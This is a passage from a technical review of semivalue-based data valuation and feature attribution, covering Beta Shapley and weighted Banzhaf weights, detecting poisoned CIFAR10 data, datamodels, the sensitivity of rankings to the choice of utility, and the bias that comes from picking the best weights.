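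This agrees with Kwon and Zou about which subset sizes reveal wrong labels, and with Wang and Jia about the benefit of an estimator that averages noise well. A weighted Banzhaf value with a small w emphasizes those sizes and has such an estimator. On the MNIST images, however, w = 1/2 gave the best result. LeNet, the small neural network used for them, may need more than 50 or 100 images before its accuracy can be used to tell good labels from bad.

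### Poisoned data and datamodels

The right coalition sizes depend on where U changes. Lin and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on CIFAR10, in which an attacker adds training images so that the model misclassifies certain test images. They define U as the model's score for the wrong label on one of these test images. U rises from near 0 to near 1 as the coalition grows from about 10% to 50% of the data, then stays flat. Removing half the training set at random has no visible effect on U, so leave-one-out gives even the poisoned images values near zero.

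The cumulative distribution of w shows how much weight each rule puts on the range where the attack takes effect. For Beta(α, 1), the share between 10% and 50% is 0.9^α − 0.5^α in a large game. That share is 59% for Beta(4, 1), 40% for the Shapley value and 19% for Beta(16, 1), the best rule for wrong labels in Kwon and Zou's tests. The Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight near 50%, at the edge of the flat region. Lin and colleagues draw w from a grid of values because nobody knows the right range in advance.

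Their estimator trains its models once and can then explain any number of predictions. Each new prediction changes only U, so explaining it requires only the stored models' outputs and a new LASSO fit. To detect poisoned data, they add knockoffs, artificial variables with no real effect, which show how large a coefficient can get by chance and so help to control the rate of false detections. The estimator can also score whole sources, such as all the images from one user, and then the individual images within a suspicious source.

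AME's regression closely resembles a datamodel, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in 2022. A datamodel predicts a trained network's output on one test example from the list of training examples it saw. The prediction is a constant b plus a coefficient θ_i for each training example present, and the fit minimises

Σ η_s [U(S) − b − Σ_(i in S) θ_i]²,

where η_s is a weight for coalitions of size s. Li and Yu point out that if η_s = p_(s−1) + p_s for sizes 1 to n−1, the coefficients differ from the scores only by a common shift, as in the section on least squares. They therefore rank training examples exactly as the probabilistic value does.

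If each example joins a coalition independently with probability a, and η_s reflects how often each coalition arises, the coefficients equal the weighted Banzhaf values with no shift.

Adding a LASSO penalty λ Σ |θ_i| to the mean squared error moves every score towards zero by λ/(2a(1−a)) and sets scores smaller than that in absolute value to zero. A ridge penalty λ Σ θ_i² divides all scores by 1 + λ/(a(1−a)). One OFA run can therefore approximate datamodels with different values of a and λ without retraining any networks. These formulas describe a fit to all 2^n coalitions. In a small sample of coalitions, the variables that mark which examples are present are correlated by chance. A LASSO fit to that sample can use those correlations to remove noise, which shrinking separately estimated scores can't do.

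Ilyas and colleagues found that how well datamodels detect training examples similar to a given target depends on η_s, the share of the data used for training. Choosing this share thus amounts to choosing among semi-values, even if the person choosing doesn't know it.

### Ordering input features

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou report that giving more weight to small coalitions, which helps to find wrong labels, doesn't always help with feature attribution. Their method therefore chooses among candidate weights separately for each prediction, using a quality measure that the user supplies.

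In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues tested how much this choice depends on the measure. They trained decision trees on nine datasets and ranked the features for 200 predictions per tree, using nine Beta Shapley values and the Banzhaf value. The insertion measure starts with no features, adds them from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and averages U over the steps, so higher is better. Their deletion measure does the same from the lowest-ranked to the highest, so lower is better. The Beta Shapley value with the best insertion result often didn't have the best deletion result.

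Insertion and deletion use different marginal contributions. Insertion adds the top-ranked feature to the empty coalition and the bottom-ranked one to a nearly full coalition. Deletion reverses this, measuring the top-ranked feature's contribution when all the others are present. A feature that is informative alone but redundant once others are known should therefore rank high for insertion and lower for deletion, so no single set of weights on coalition sizes can suit both.

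Li and colleagues trace the problem to linearity. Ranking by a probabilistic value is the same as first fitting an additive function to U. For each k, the ranking then selects the k features that maximise half the difference between the function's value on those features and its value on the rest. If U has strong interactions, these may be the wrong features. TreeGrad-Ranker instead uses gradient ascent on U itself to find a good set. Its first step gives the Banzhaf value, and the final scores are the average gradients over 100 steps. It was clearly better than the probabilistic values on insertion and competitive on deletion, even when the baselines used the best Beta weights for each prediction. Its objective is close to the two measures combined, so these results partly reflect optimising for the test. The method also needs gradients, which are fast to compute for decision trees but not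 for models in general.

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) trains a neural network to output the Beta Shapley scores of all features at once. The network learns from a least-squares loss, so training doesn't require exact scores. It explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, the same time as FastSHAP, an earlier network that outputs Shapley values. Its inclusion score, which measures the classifier's accuracy as pixels are added in order of importance, was 27% better than FastSHAP's on average. Since the methods are so similar, much of the gain probably comes from the weights. Panda and colleagues chose α and β, which set the weights, from a fixed list of eight pairs. If they chose using the test images, some of the 27% gain would be due to luck.

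They derive their least-squares weights by assuming that neighbouring size weights are nearly equal, but they don't need this approximation. For Beta(1, β), their weights are already proportional to p_(s−1) + p_s, so the differences between scores are correct for any number of players. For Beta(α, 1), replacing n−s in the denominator with n−s+α−1 also makes these differences correct. All the scores may still be shifted by the same amount, but this doesn't change how pixels are ranked.

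To value training data, Panda and colleagues replace retraining with a vote among the nearest neighbours in the coalition. On a dataset of house-number photographs, scoring took 1.3 minutes after 30 minutes of training, compared with 456 minutes for a Shapley method designed for nearest-neighbour models. Both methods detected wrong labels about equally well. But the scores are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the training examples may have different values for the original network.

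### Choices of utility that reorder the scores

The definition of U can matter as much as the weights. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied three choices that practitioners often leave open: the utility of very small coalitions, the relative cost of different kinds of error, and a monotone transformation of the performance measure. Such a transformation preserves the ranking of models but changes the size of the marginal contributions, so it can reorder the examples.

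The median training example moved considerably in the ranking. Shapley rankings were especially sensitive to the treatment of small coalitions, while Banzhaf rankings hardly changed, because the Banzhaf value gives these coalitions almost no weight. The rules were about equally unstable for the other two choices. Beta(16, 1) did best at finding wrong labels, but it gives small coalitions even more weight than the Shapley value does, so it should be more sensitive to their treatment.

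When the scores were used to drop the bottom 10% of the data, 2% to 5% of all examples were kept or dropped depending on the choice of utility. When the scores determine payments to data owners, whoever chooses the utility can favour some owners while making only choices that look reasonable. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) proposes a robustness score for detecting such cases. The score was low in the same settings where different utilities gave weakly correlated rankings.

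### The bias from keeping the best weights

No rule is best everywhere, so it is sensible to try several, and methods such as OFA make this possible with almost no extra computation. However, the best measured result overstates the true performance of the chosen rule on average. If K rules are equally good and their measured results have independent normal errors with standard deviation e, the best result exceeds the true value by an average of about 1.67e for K = 13 and 1.89e for K = 21.

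Rules that share a sample usually have correlated errors. If every pair has correlation ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ). For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 validation examples, e is 0.013, and the best of 13 equally good rules looks better than it is by 0.021 if the errors are independent and by 0.007 if ρ = 0.9. In Kwon and Zou's experiment with 25% of the data, the average advantage of Beta(16, 1) over the Shapley value was only 0.008, although averaging over 15 datasets and 50 repetitions makes that figure much more reliable than a single comparison.

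For each dataset, Li and Yu report only the best of 21 weighted Banzhaf values and compare it with rules whose weights are fixed. Their detection results are averages over ten seeds, typically with a standard error of about 0.006, so picking the best of 21 could raise the score by roughly 0.01 through seed noise alone. This is far too little to explain the gap on the cpu data, where the best weighted Banzhaf value had an F1-score of 0.77 and the ordinary Banzhaf value 0.65. A bigger problem is that they chose the weight parameter w using the true list of flipped labels. Someone cleaning a real dataset has no such list and may not find the best w.

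Using the same validation examples to define U and evaluate the final model introduces a second source of bias. The scores then favour training examples that happen to help on those validation examples, and choosing the weights on them adds to the bias. Using separate sets to compute U, choose the weights, and report the result avoids both problems. For mislabelled data, a few hundred hand-checked labels can serve as the set for choosing the weights.

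In feature attribution, choosing the best weights for each prediction isn't biased if U is exact and the user wants the highest insertion score. Bias arises when the same noisy evaluations produce both the scores and the insertion curve, because a feature whose evaluations are too high by chance rises in the ranking, and the same errors then make its rank look correct. Recomputing the curve with fresh evaluations removes this bias. It takes at most n+1 evaluations for each ranking, and candidate weights that give the same order can share them.
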